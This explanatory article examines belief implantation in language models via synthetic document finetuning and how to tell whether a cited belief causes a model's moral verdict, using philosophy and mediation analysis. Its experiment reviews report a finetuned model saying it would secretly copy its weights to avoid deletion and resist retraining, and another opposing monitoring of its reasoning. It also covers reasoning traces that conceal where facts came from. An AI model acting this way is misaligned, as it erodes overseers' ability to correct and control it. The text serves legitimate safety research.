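# Does a language model's moral verdict rest on the implanted belief it cites?

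## What does it mean to implant a belief in a language model?

A language model is a neural network that estimates which word or piece of a word is likely to come next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. The software picks a next piece, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. What the network has learned is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts to make its predictions fit real text better. The first and longest round of training, called pretraining, uses an enormous body of web pages, books and code. Finetuning is any later round on a smaller set of texts chosen for a purpose, such as getting the model to answer questions helpfully.

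Many current models write at some length before they answer. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and the final answer is the part after it that responds to the user. The model generates both piece by piece, and when it writes the answer, the trace is part of the text it is continuing. The trace can therefore influence the answer, though it may not have done so in a given case.

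Implanting a belief means training a model, or instructing it in its prompt, to treat a chosen proposition as true. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) loosely define belief in a fact as behaving consistently with it in a wide range of contexts. They say it is uncertain whether language models have beliefs in any meaningful sense. The word "belief" is best read as shorthand for a pattern of behaviour and the internal activity that goes with it.

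Researchers implant beliefs mostly for safety work. They can build a deliberately flawed model to study, overwrite dangerous knowledge with harmless falsehoods, or give a model a false belief that leads it to expose its own misbehavior. In one demonstration, Wang and colleagues implanted the claim that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". A model instructed to insert security holes then sometimes wrote such comments, which would help a reviewer find the holes. They urge caution about using the technique outside the laboratory, partly because models that expect people to rewrite their beliefs may put less trust in what people tell them.

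### Synthetic document finetuning

The standard method for implanting a belief is synthetic document finetuning, further training on many machine-written documents that all take the belief for granted. Wang and colleagues described a general pipeline in April 2025, and *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) refined it that October. One of the claims it tested was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F).

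1. The researchers write a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences. The length has a purpose. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, would a year on Earth still last as long? A one-line claim leaves that open, and a full description can settle it.
2. They boil the description down to a list of key facts.
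3. For each key fact, a language model brainstorms the types of document that might naturally mention it (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), then specific ideas within each type, then writes the documents themselves.
4. A model criticises each document and rewrites it, mainly to make it consistent with the description.
5. The researchers put a short tag at the front of every document, mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages, and finetune on the lot as though it were more pretraining text.

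For each claim, Slocum and colleagues finetuned a model on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages. Most of their results come from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The synthetic documents were about 500 tokens (word pieces) long, and generating a full set cost around $80. They are written as if the claim were true, but they contain no instructions to believe it and don't need to look like conversations. After finetuning, the model treats the claim as true when it talks to users.

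Slocum and colleagues also varied the training documents to see which features matter. Models typically began to adopt the claim somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. It helped a good deal if the documents were consistent with the universe context and stated its content directly. Realism helped much less, and it made no difference whether the documents attributed the claim to famous institutions, invented ones or none. To test variety, they held the total at 40,000 documents and compared paraphrases of the universe context with documents from a growing number of distinct writing prompts. Variety hardly mattered on direct questions about the claim, but it greatly improved results on tasks that drew on the claim only indirectly, such as rough estimates of quantities several steps removed from it. This result is the most useful one for interpreting a reasoning trace, because a model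 can state an implanted claim fluently even when the claim has little effect on the rest of its reasoning.

Training material other than documents can also work. Slocum and colleagues got similar results from synthetic conversations, provided they trained on the user's turns as well as the assistant's. *Consciousness Cluster* used just 600 examples to train models to say that they are conscious.

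### Prompting and weight editing

The easiest alternative is to state the claim in the prompt. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the effect lasts only while the text is there. Slocum and colleagues had a Claude model write 20 persuasive prompts for each claim and kept the most effective. Pasting in the universe context alone worked less well. They also tried telling the model to pretend that the claim was true.

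When a claim is in the prompt, a model can identify the prompt as the source and usually does. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, found that when an unmodified Qwen3-8B, a small open model, went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source. They wanted a single model that would treat any fact placed in a marked slot of the prompt as its own knowledge, so they finetuned on documents about thousands of different facts, each document preceded by its fact in the slot. On simple questions about facts not used in training, the share of answers that relied on the fact without mentioning the slot rose from 9% for the original model to 86% after training on ten thousand facts.

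A further stage of training rewarded the model for acting on the fact without ever naming the slot in the reasoning trace or the answer, and such mentions became even rarer. The facts still came from the prompt even though the trace now described their origin differently, which is a reason not to take such descriptions at face value.

Weight editing locates the place in the network that links two concepts and overwrites the link directly, without a training run. The classic example changes "The capital of France is Paris" to "The capital of France is Rome". Slocum and colleagues tried a leading technique of this kind, AlphaEdit, and had to split each universe context into single-sentence edits with a short subject and a short object. Sentences with too little context ("The amendment passed by 52%-48%") did not form a coherent story, while longer ones blurred the internal representation that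 the technique needs to isolate. The claim "AI systems are persons" would fit this format, but an account of why they are persons and what follows from it would not. In Slocum and colleagues' comparison, weight editing did poorly almost everywhere, and only finetuning on documents produced beliefs that usually survived a challenge.

### Metaphysical beliefs and moral verdicts

A metaphysical belief is a belief about what exists or what something fundamentally is. Examples are "AI systems are persons", "this model is conscious" and "two running copies of a model are a single individual". A belief about the baking temperature of a cake is not metaphysical, and neither are most of the propositions that researchers have implanted so far. *Social Priors* (2026) sorts the implanted propositions into facts about the world, facts about the model's own situation (such as how its developers train and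 grade it) and claims about how AI systems behave. Beliefs about what an AI system is are close to the last two categories but don't fit squarely into either.

Such claims matter to ethics because most moral views give special protection to certain kinds of being. If a thing can suffer or has interests of its own, people can wrong it, and philosophers call it a moral patient. Developers already treat whether AI models are moral patients as an open question. *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution* reports that Anthropic, in its constitution for its Claude models, aims neither to overstate nor to dismiss the likelihood that Claude is one.

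A metaphysical claim yields a moral verdict only when combined with a moral premise, though, for example that it is wrong to destroy a person for convenience. A model may already have absorbed that premise from ordinary text, in which case training only needs to supply the claim about AI systems. But the training documents may supply both. The universe context in *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour*, an experiment on AI personhood, ends with the statement that the systems' interests create genuine claims on the people who deploy them. A model could repeat that moral conclusion without deriving it. Slocum and colleagues tested isolated factual beliefs and say they did not study normative ones, so there is less evidence that their method works for moral beliefs than for beliefs about cakes.

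An invented example shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose researchers have finetuned a model on documents that presuppose that AI systems are persons. A firm asks the model whether it may permanently delete an old customer-service assistant to save on storage. The model writes a trace and then an answer:

> The firm owns the assistant, and no customer depends on it any more. Storage costs money every month. **But AI systems are persons, and a storage bill is no reason to end a person's existence.** I should advise against this.
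>
> *No, deleting the assistant would be wrong. Keep an archived copy instead.*

The implanted belief is the proposition that AI systems are persons. The sentence in bold is the cited step, where that belief appears as a reason, and the words in italics are the verdict. Although the belief and the cited step share their wording, the cited step is one sentence in one trace, while the belief, if the model has one, is a lasting disposition that training left in the weights and that could shape an answer that never mentions persons. The second half of the bold sentence also contains the moral premise, and the trace doesn't show whether that premise came from the finetuning or was there before.

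### Why a trained model brings the claim up

Such a sentence can appear for a reason that has little to do with moral reasoning. Slocum and colleagues found that models finetuned on the synthetic documents alone, without the tag and the web pages, bring up the implanted subject where it does not belong. One set of documents claimed that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had strong trial results and unanimous approval. The researchers then asked the model questions that were more or less closely related to the drug. In one example, the model mentioned Relyvrio when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. In another, a user wanted help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, and the model suggested a character who reviews the Relyvrio results after losing her sister to ALS.

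The cause seems to be the narrowness of the training material. When every document concerns the same claim, a constant bias towards that claim improves the model's predictions, so the model learns the bias along with the content. Slocum and colleagues found this bias in a small model's internal activity. They ran the model on 2,000 passages of ordinary web text, unrelated to the implanted claim, before and after finetuning, and took the average difference in its activity. That difference decoded into words related to the claim. Pushing the finetuned model's activity further in the same direction made it write text resembling the training documents. The effect is not limited to this training method. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* reports that learning a single new fact can cause a model to apply that fact inappropriately in unrelated contexts.

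In another test, Slocum and colleagues told finetuned models that they had recently learned something false and asked them to identify it. In a second version, the models were told that the recent information was true. The models named the implanted subject at similar rates in both versions. The researchers conclude that the models name the subject because it is prominent, whether or not they treat it as true.

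The tag and the web pages in the fifth step of the pipeline counter this. From the web pages, the model learns that most text is about other things. The tag appears before every synthetic document, but the model isn't trained to predict the tag itself, so it learns to produce the claim when the tag is there and not to bring it up otherwise. Together the two measures substantially reduced the stray mentions and left the belief largely intact, but the finished models still raised the implanted subject somewhat more often than the original model did. Training on fewer documents also reduced the mentions, but it weakened the belief.

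A model trained without these precautions does not always make stray mentions of the implanted belief. The personhood experiment used no web pages, yet its author reports, from informal conversations, that the model mostly did not mention moral personhood unless the context contained a reminder, such as the year 2027 or the phrase "long-horizon". This may be partly because the experiment used far fewer documents than Slocum and colleagues did. A question about deleting an AI system, however, is almost certain to contain such a reminder.

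How often a model mentions an implanted claim depends partly on choices about training data that have nothing to do with ethics. A citation is good evidence that the belief produced the verdict only if the model would have been much less likely to cite the belief had it played no part. If the training data makes the model likely to mention the claim anyway, the citation is weaker evidence. In the example, the model might have advised the firm to keep an archived copy even before finetuning, simply because archiving is cautious and cheap, and finetuning might only have added the sentence about persons. Or the belief might have changed the model's answer from yes to no. The trace would read the same in both cases, so the citation alone doesn't show which one happened.

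## What would show that a cited belief caused the verdict?

People, too, can give reasons that did not move them, and philosophers have long studied how these differ from reasons that did. Donald Davidson's paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) is the usual starting point. Davidson holds that a reason for acting consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. For example, a man might go to church because he wants to please his mother and believes that going will please her. The deletion example has nearly the same structure. The moral premise, that a storage bill is no reason to end a person's existence, corresponds to the attitude. According to the implanted belief, the deletion is the kind of act that the premise forbids.

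A person can have both parts of a reason, perform the action, and still not have acted for that reason. In one of Davidson's examples, somebody poisons Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. Either wish would make sense of the poisoning, and the poisoner could be wrong about which one motivated it. Davidson concluded that the reason a person acts on is the one that causes the action. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, reads the main argument as an appeal to the lack of an alternative, since it is hard to explain what "because" adds in "she did it because she had that reason" if the link isn't causal.

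Most philosophers agree with Davidson that reasons cause actions. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, accepts this conclusion but considers Davidson's argument faulty, since critics such as Ginet, Wilson and Sehon have met his challenge to explain acting for a reason without appealing to causes. Capraru argues instead that people often do what they have reason to do, which would be an astonishing coincidence if their reasons had no influence. That argument is weak for a finetuned model, whose reasons and verdicts may match because it learned both from the same documents.

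### Holding a belief for a reason

Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justification, call the link between a belief and the reason for which a person holds it the basing relation. According to *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most analyses are causal, meaning that the reason has to produce or sustain the belief. On "doxastic" accounts, it is enough that the person also believes the reason is a good one. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, also describes a dispositional account, on which the person would tend to give up the belief if they lost the reason, and an account that appeals to what the person would say to defend the belief.

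If the firm wants to know whether the advice would change if the developer undid the training, the causal and dispositional accounts fit its question better, because both depend on what would happen to the verdict without the reason. If a belief's basis is instead whatever the believer would say in its defence, a trace that cites personhood is enough to establish the basis, but it doesn't show whether the advice would change.

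Keith Lehrer's story of a superstitious lawyer, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows that someone can defend a belief with a good argument that isn't what makes them hold it. The lawyer's client has committed seven murders, and everyone believes he committed an eighth. The lawyer reads the cards and concludes that the client is innocent of the eighth. He then finds a complicated argument that proves it. But the case is so gruesome that the argument alone could not overcome his wish to see the culprit caught, and only the cards keep him convinced. Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge, and Alvin Goldman disagreed. On either view, people who heard only the argument in court would not learn that the lawyer's belief depended on the cards.

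Causation alone is not enough for basing, though. In an example of Alvin Plantinga's, a man suddenly sees Sylvia and is so rattled that he drops his tea, scalds his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not a reason for it. In Davidson's similar example about action, a climber wants to be rid of the man on his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. Something similar could happen in finetuning if learning that AI systems are persons made a model write like a campaigner, and that style might then produce strict verdicts about everything.

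Kevin McCain's solution is to count only direct causes. Roughly, a reason is a direct cause of a belief if changing the reason would change the belief while everything else that matters stays fixed. In Plantinga's example, only the pain counts as a direct cause. Experimenters run a similar test on a reasoning trace when they remove one sentence, leave the rest alone and see whether the answer changes. Oddly, McCain's account implies that if Sally infers B from A and then C from B, her belief in C rests on B but not on A. Applied to a model, the account would imply that the verdict rests on the sentence just before it but not on the stored belief behind that sentence.

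A further problem is overdetermination, where two causes are each sufficient. The encyclopedia's example is a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle. Either the corner legs or the middle leg can hold the table up alone. The table still stands if someone saws off the middle leg, but that doesn't show that the leg had no part in holding it up.

### Five ways to reach the same sentence

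At least five processes could lead the trained model to write that AI systems are persons and then advise the firm against deletion. They differ in what should happen when researchers keep that claim out of the trace, however it is worded, and let the model finish.

1. The belief works through the written step. The model writes the sentence, and the rest of the trace and the answer build on it. Without the sentence, the verdict should move back towards what the untrained model would have given.
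2. The belief works unwritten. Training has changed how the network handles a question about deleting an assistant, so it already leans towards "wrong" and the sentence adds nothing. The verdict should survive without the sentence, and should change only if researchers weaken the belief in the weights.
3. Training shifts the persona. The documents have given the model an earnest, protective character, which both condemns deletion and talks about persons. The verdict should again survive, and a model with the same character but without the claim should give it too. Verdicts on unrelated questions may also have become stricter.
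4. The verdict comes first and the model fetches a reason for it, which is post hoc rationalisation. Without the sentence the verdict should stay the same, and the model will probably offer some other reason, such as the low cost of an archive.
5. Training only makes the topic salient. The sentence is a stray mention of the kind that Slocum and colleagues found, and the untrained model would have reached the same verdict. Removing the sentence should change nothing, and the trained and untrained models should agree.

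Removing the sentence therefore detects influence that passes through it, but can't distinguish between the other four processes. The processes can also occur together. If the model reaches its verdict before writing the sentence, the verdict still has a cause, perhaps the unwritten belief or the persona. And if the sentence and the persona are each enough to produce the verdict, removing the sentence won't change the verdict, so the test will miss any influence the sentence had.

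A persona shift would explain the verdict without being the model's reason for it. *Epistemic Reasons II*, a guide to the philosophical literature, draws the same distinction with a brain lesion that gives someone beliefs: the lesion is a reason why she has them, but she has no reasons of her own for them. To detect such a shift, researchers need a second finetuned model that shares everything with the first except the implanted claim. (Whether models really adopt such personas is a question for other experiments.)

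One way to approximate this is to train models on opposite beliefs and compare them. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) measures each effect as the difference between a model with a negative belief and a model with its positive counterpart. This cancels out any effects of finetuning that don't depend on the content. As a check, the researchers compared the models' accuracy on factual questions, which the beliefs should not affect. In two of the three models the difference was at most 2.5 points, but in Qwen3-8B accuracy was 1.5 to 5.5 points lower with negative beliefs, a sign that training on opposite beliefs can have side effects that don't cancel out. The problem could be worse for beliefs about personhood. Documents that present AI systems as mere tools may well produce a businesslike persona, and the comparison would then count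 the difference in persona as an effect of the belief.

The documents can also teach the behaviour directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) warns that if training documents show AI models behaving in the way being studied, a finetuned model could simply imitate them. So documents for a personhood experiment should not show AI systems refusing to delete other AI systems.

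### What a citation is worth

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much a citation should change the odds that a verdict is mediated, meaning that the model reached it through the implanted belief, whether or not it wrote the belief down. The odds after seeing the citation are the odds before reading the trace, multiplied by how often the model cites the belief when the verdict is mediated and divided by how often it cites the belief when the verdict is not mediated.

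All the figures here are invented. Suppose that mediation is as likely as not before anyone reads the trace, and that the model cites personhood in 80% of mediated cases and 60% of unmediated ones. Then the probability of mediation, given a citation, is

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.57.

The citation raises the estimate from 50% to 57%. If the model cites personhood in only 10% of the cases where that belief did not cause the verdict, the same calculation gives 89%.

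The probability of mediation after a citation also depends on the starting probability. If mediation starts at 20%, a citation raises it to 25% when unmediated verdicts cite the belief 60% of the time, and to 67% when they cite it 10% of the time. A missing citation is evidence against mediation but not proof, because one mediated verdict in five doesn't cite the belief. If mediation starts at 50%, a trace that never mentions personhood lowers it to 33% with the 60% rate and 18% with the 10% rate.

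Reading more traces shows how often the model cites the belief overall, but not how often it does so in unmediated cases, where the belief makes no difference to the verdict. Researchers could roughly estimate that second rate from questions on which training left the verdict unchanged. The estimate could still mislead, because the belief might have replaced an earlier reason for the same verdict.

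The training recipe affects this rate. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that in early experiments the models stated the implanted belief when asked about it but often failed to use it in later tasks. The researchers therefore left out the tag and the ordinary web text that Slocum and colleagues had added to reduce stray mentions. That makes sense for testing whether a belief can influence behaviour. But if it increases idle mentions as much as useful ones, it also makes a citation weaker evidence that the belief caused the verdict.

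### Splitting the effect of training

Interventions can give better evidence of what caused a verdict than reading the reasoning trace. If researchers ask the trained and untrained models the same moral question many times, the difference in how often the two models answer "wrong" is the total effect of training. Mediation analysis splits this effect into a part that runs through an intermediate variable, here the reasoning trace, and a part that does not.

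*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) explains why indirect effects are harder to measure than direct ones. Researchers can measure a direct effect by changing the cause while holding the intermediate variable constant. This method doesn't work for an indirect effect, because holding a variable constant never blocks the direct path. Pearl illustrates the solution with a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease.

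- The natural direct effect compares patients on the drug with patients off it, while each patient takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug.
- The natural indirect effect leaves everyone off the drug, but gives each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

With patients this is mostly a thought experiment, since nobody can observe the same person both on and off the drug at the same moment. It is much more practical with language models. Researchers can run a question through the untrained model, copy its trace into the trained model and collect the answer, then do the reverse. Training corresponds to the drug in Pearl's example, the trace to the aspirin, and the verdict to the patient's recovery.

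Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, applied these definitions to hints in a prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. For the direct effect, they added the hint but kept the trace the model had written without it. For the indirect effect, they removed the hint but supplied the trace the model had written with it. With the professor hint, traces that did not name the hint still made the hinted answer more likely in all three small models and on all three question sets. So a trace can pass on a hint's influence without mentioning the hint, although the automatic judge that decided whether a trace named the hint had a recall of only 31%, so some of these traces may have named it. Zaman and Srivastava also point out that a trace can mention a hint that did not drive the decision.

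For a cited belief, the intermediate variable can be whether the trace includes the step "AI systems are persons", rather than the whole trace. The next table gives invented results for a set of questions about deleting AI systems. In this example, the trained model writes the step in every trace unless researchers keep it out, and the other two models never write it.

| Model | Step in the trace? | Share of "wrong" verdicts |
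|---|---|---|
| Untrained | No | 20% |
| Trained on the claim | Yes | 60% |
| Trained on the claim | Kept out | 50% |
| Trained in the same style, without the claim | No | 40% |

Training raises the share of "wrong" verdicts from 20% to 60%, a total effect of 40 points. Keeping the step out lowers the trained model's share to 50%, so 10 points depend on the written step. That 50% is still 10 points above the 40% for the model trained only in the same style, and those 10 points come from the unwritten belief. The remaining 20 points, from 20% to 40%, appear without any claim about persons and come from style, including any persona shift. If the implanted belief put the step in the trace, the belief accounts for half of the total effect, including the quarter that depends on the step.

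This split assumes that taking out the step removes only its content and leaves the rest of the trace coherent. Taking it out also shortens the trace, which may itself make the model do better or worse. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) proposes that before crediting the written steps, researchers should show that extra computation without the relevant content does not have the same effect. Here, they could replace the step with an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

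The style-trained model must also match the trained one in everything except the claim. If its documents are less emotional, for example, the effect of the extra emotion in the personhood documents will be counted as an effect of unwritten belief. And the claim must affect nothing in the trace except the sentences that state it. The finding about unnamed hints makes this doubtful. A model that treats AI systems as persons might write "the assistant has served the firm for years" instead of "the firm owns the assistant", which would support the verdict without mentioning personhood. In the table, this influence would count as unwritten belief, although it ran through the text. Pearl calls an effect along one chosen causal chain a path-specific effect, and shows that estimating such effects generally requires much stronger assumptions than simply dividing an effect into direct and indirect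 parts.

Sampling error can also produce a gap between two rows. If the underlying rates were equal, a 10-point gap would arise by chance about 15% of the time with 100 answers per row, and almost never with 1,000.

The easiest assumption to miss is additivity, meaning that each influence adds the same number of points whether or not the others are present. The three parts are successive differences between 60 and 20, so they would add up to 40 whatever the two middle figures were. Their sum is therefore no evidence for additivity.

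### Putting the sentence into the untrained model

Researchers can also test additivity by inserting the sentence "AI systems are persons" into the untrained model's trace and letting the model continue. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) uses this kind of insertion with hints. If the sentence always adds 10 points, the share of "wrong" verdicts should rise from 20% to 30%. A rise to 45% would show that it doesn't always add 10 points.

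The sentence now makes a difference of 25 points in the untrained model and 10 in the trained one. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, distinguishes these two quantities. Removal measures how much of an effect depends on the intermediate variable, and insertion measures how much of it that variable can explain without the direct effect. The two measures agree when the causes do not interact, but can differ greatly when they do.

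In Pearl's example, which uses invented data, a training programme raises students' pass rate by 46 points and also gets them to do more homework. If homework had stayed at its old level, the programme would have raised the pass rate by only 32 points, so about 30% of the gain depends on the extra homework. But the extra homework without the programme would have raised it by 3.5 points, about 7% of the gain, so homework helps most in combination with the programme. The sentence about persons shows the opposite pattern. It has the most effect when nothing else is pushing the verdict towards "wrong", perhaps because the persona and the unwritten belief, when present, already change many of the verdicts that it could have changed.

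*Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) restates a four-part division by Tyler VanderWeele that keeps such interactions separate. Taking the absence of the step as the baseline, the invented figures divide as follows:

- Training adds 30 points when the step is absent (from 20% to 50%).
- The reference interaction, which counts how the step and training combine when the step is already present before training, is zero, because the untrained model never writes it.
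- The step adds 25 points in the untrained model.
- The mediated interaction takes away 15 points, because the step adds 15 points less in the trained model than in the untrained one.

The sum is again 40, but the sentence's contribution now depends on where we start. If we add it to the untrained model before anything else, it contributes 25 of the 40 points, leaving 15 for style and the unwritten belief together. If we start from the trained model and remove it, its contribution is 10. A careful report would give both figures.

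A difference in how often the step appears can produce a similar mismatch even if the causes don't interact. Suppose the trained model had written the step in only 40% of its traces, and the step raised the share by 25 points wherever it appeared. Keeping it out would then lower the overall share by 10 points, while inserting it into every trace would raise the share by 25. Before concluding that the causes interact, researchers should insert the step as often as the trained model writes it.

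The rise to 45% also shows that a sentence can act as a premise in a model that has no lasting tendency to treat it as true. Nobody has implanted anything in the untrained model, yet the sentence changes its verdicts. The model presumably already had the moral premise, so once the trace calls AI systems persons, the conclusion follows easily.

The same could happen in the trained model. Finetuning might have made personhood so prominent that the model writes a sentence about it whenever deletion comes up, without affecting how it treats AI systems elsewhere. That sentence could then push the verdict towards "wrong". Removing it would lower the share of "wrong" verdicts, just as it would if a stored belief were involved. If a stored belief affected the verdict entirely without being written down, removing the sentence would leave the share unchanged. Removing the sentence therefore tests whether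 the sentence affects the verdict, not whether a stored belief does. The comparison between 50% and 40% in the table is more useful for testing the belief, because both models answer without the sentence and only one of them has learned the claim.

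## Does teaching a model that AIs are persons or conscious change its moral verdicts?

Nobody has yet made all of these comparisons with a model trained to believe that AI systems are persons. The closest attempt is the personhood experiment mentioned earlier, a small project that implanted an invented news story in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. In the story, set in 2027, a research group called the Machine Cognition Consortium assesses fourteen "long-horizon" AI agents, which work for long periods and remember what they have done. It concludes that eleven of them are moral persons because they have self-knowledge and form their own goals. In the consortium's view, whether they can suffer affects only what kind of protection people owe them.

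The author generated 6,903 documents of about 1,000 tokens each and trained the model on the whole set three times. The model then scored high on tests of whether it treated the finding as true. The original model also did well when the author put the universe context in its prompt.

### A theft and seven audits

The first test of the model's moral views used a scenario set in early 2028, in which a long-horizon AI system steals money from its user's bitcoin wallet. The AI says it deserved the money because it had to write degrading clickbait without pay. The author used a Claude model to write ten questions about the case, such as who bears responsibility, and five variants of each. Another Claude model judged whether each answer sympathised more with the AI, the human or neither.

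The original model almost never sided with the AI, while the finetuned model did so in 38% of its answers. With the universe context in its prompt, the original model sided with the AI far more often than the finetuned model did. The author guesses that the finetuned model needs a reminder such as the date, which most of the questions don't contain, whereas a prompt keeps the finding in context. The prompted model may also have been going along with its user, since a prompt that argues at length for AI personhood is a strong hint about which answer the user would like.

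The 38% comes from a single story, in which the AI is the thief and the human is the exploiter, and the author warns against reading too much into it. The experiment also lacks the most important control for this question, a model trained on similar documents without the claim. The author wrote an opposite universe context, in which the consortium finds that the systems are not persons, but used it only to grade the belief tests, not to train a comparison model. The 38% also doesn't show how often the model cited the finding, because the judge scored only which side each answer favoured.

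A longer test used Petri, a tool in which one language model talks to the model under test and another scores the conversation. The test covered seven scenarios, with five conversations of up to 30 turns in each. Some of the original model's runs failed, so many comparisons are between five conversations and four.

The finetuned model changed most in a scenario where the auditor interviews it about AI welfare. It consistently brought up the consortium, and when the auditor objected that no such body existed, it wavered between admitting it had made the consortium up and insisting it was real. It also called itself a moral person, although the finding covers eleven systems from 2027 that do not include Qwen3-32B. In one conversation, it said it would secretly copy its weights to another server to avoid deletion and would resist training meant to remove this disposition. But it said it would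 not disable its own shutdown, because that would subvert the operator's control.

Some of this is recitation, since the model claimed to have goals "not specified in any prompt or reward signal" and the universe context describes the fictional systems in almost the same words. The universe context doesn't mention the secret copying, though. The model may have inferred it from personhood, or some of the 6,903 documents may have discussed it. The judge also marked the model down for inventing the consortium, so the scores overstate how much the model's moral views changed.

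In five workplace scenarios, the finetuned and original models behaved much alike. One of these closely resembles the example of the customer-service assistant: a routine cost-cutting request asks the model to delete a long-running AI service that has said it would like to continue. In another, the model has to choose between a human and an AI with equal needs. (The remaining scenario, about confidential evidence that AI systems are suffering harm, is of little use. The finetuned model kept inventing calls to software tools, and its bad scores mostly reflect that.)

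The author concludes that the belief had little effect except in contexts that bring it up. That may be right, but Petri's scores are a poor measure of moral verdicts because most of them record misconduct, such as deception. A model that openly advised against deleting the service but left the decision to the operator might score no worse than one that deleted it without comment.

The best example of a cited step comes from an informal conversation. A user finds a new model annoying and asks whether it is OK to delete it permanently. The finetuned model replies that people are generally free to delete a local copy. The user then adds that the new model is a long-horizon agent. The next reasoning trace contains the consortium's assessment, the point that deleting an agent that meets the criteria could be like ending a person's life, and a plan to suggest alternatives such as deactivation.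 It also includes the caveat that the user would first have to find out whether this agent meets the criteria.

The model raised the finding only after the user mentioned the kind of system the finding covers, as we would expect if it had learned the content and not just a habit of talking about persons. But the phrase "long-horizon" could have made the model more cautious either by leading it to write the sentence about the assessment or independently of that sentence. Nobody tested which by removing the sentence and letting the model continue.

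The training method may partly explain why the belief had so little effect in the workplace scenarios. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* compares two methods. Finetuning on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views also affected a separate task that measures gender bias. Finetuning on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy or medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of answers to direct questions, but not behaviour on other tasks. The two methods covered different subjects, which may account for some of the difference, but the results suggest that training a model to voice a view in conversation may affect its conduct more than training it on documents that report the view as fact.

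### Training GPT-4.1 to say that it is conscious

In *Consciousness Cluster*, researchers used 600 short conversational examples to finetune GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that normally denies being conscious. They trained it to say that it is conscious and has feelings, while still describing itself as an AI. They then measured 20 preferences that the examples did not mention.

The finetuned model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down. It also expressed opposition to people monitoring its reasoning, a desire for lasting memory and more independence, and the view that AI systems deserve moral consideration. Only the last is strictly a moral verdict, and the others are closer to wishes. The researchers saw no clear change in the attitudes it expressed toward having a physical body or toward red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

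The model's actions changed too. When a simulated colleague invited it to contribute to a proposal for monitoring AI systems' reasoning, it sometimes added clauses to protect those systems' privacy. It did this openly and only when invited, and it kept helping with tasks that it said conflicted with its preferences.

The researchers trained several other models for comparison. One learned to say that it was running on a toaster, and its preferences did not differ significantly from those of the original GPT-4.1, so learning a strange claim about itself isn't enough to produce the effect. To check for effects of the format, they trained another to deny being conscious in equally short answers. A third learned to say that it was a conscious human, and it behaved somewhat differently from the conscious AI.

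When the researchers presented the work online, a reader pointed out a possibility that these controls don't rule out. A model that has learned to report feelings in one setting may become more likely to report related things, such as a wish not to be shut down, in others. The toaster model can't test for this, because learning to claim that it runs on a toaster doesn't weaken a model's habit of denying feelings.

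The same reader suspected that the effect might depend on training answers that didn't sound like an AI. James Chua, one of the researchers, checked this by retraining on answers the model had generated itself, and the effect grew stronger. He thinks this happened because these answers were longer and talked about consciousness much more. The result removes the worry about unnatural text, but it means the size of the effect may depend on how prominent consciousness is in the training data, as well as on whether the model accepts the claim.

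The open models Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1 shifted in the same directions, but less. Prompting the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious had a much stronger effect than finetuning, much as in the theft dispute. Claude Opus 4.0 and 4.1, which say they are unsure whether they are conscious, showed a similar pattern of preferences without extra training.

GPT-4.1 does not write a reasoning trace before it answers, so its preferences shifted without a trace citing the new belief. The answer itself can still contain reasons, though. If the model first says it has feelings and then gives an opinion on shutdown, the first statement may influence the opinion. The researchers could have tested this by making the model state its opinion first, but they measured its preferences without manipulating the reasons it gave.

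### Argument or role?

Readers of *Consciousness Cluster* disagreed about why the preferences appeared. One argued that they follow from the new belief by ordinary moral reasoning. On this view, GPT-4.1 already had opinions about how people should treat a conscious AI, and training only added the premise that it is conscious.

To test this, he asked the original GPT-4.1 to rate twenty ways of treating a conscious AI from bad to good. It gave +5 to granting moral consideration, +4 to greater autonomy, −4 to deleting the AI's weights and −5 to using it purely as a tool. The ratings correlated at 0.77 with the published results, so they account for about 59% of the variation across the twenty items. Red-teaming, on which finetuning had no clear effect, got 0. A physical body got +2, although the finetuned model did not clearly express a wish for one. He called this a low-effort experiment because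 it used one prompt and one answer.

Another reader thought it more likely that the model was playing a role. Human writing associates conscious machines with self-preservation, independence and a dislike of surveillance. Saying "I am conscious" might activate all these associations without the model drawing any conclusions from the statement. As evidence, this reader noted that prompting and finetuning have similar effects, that the models remain cooperative, and that the effects are weaker in what the models do than in what they say about themselves.

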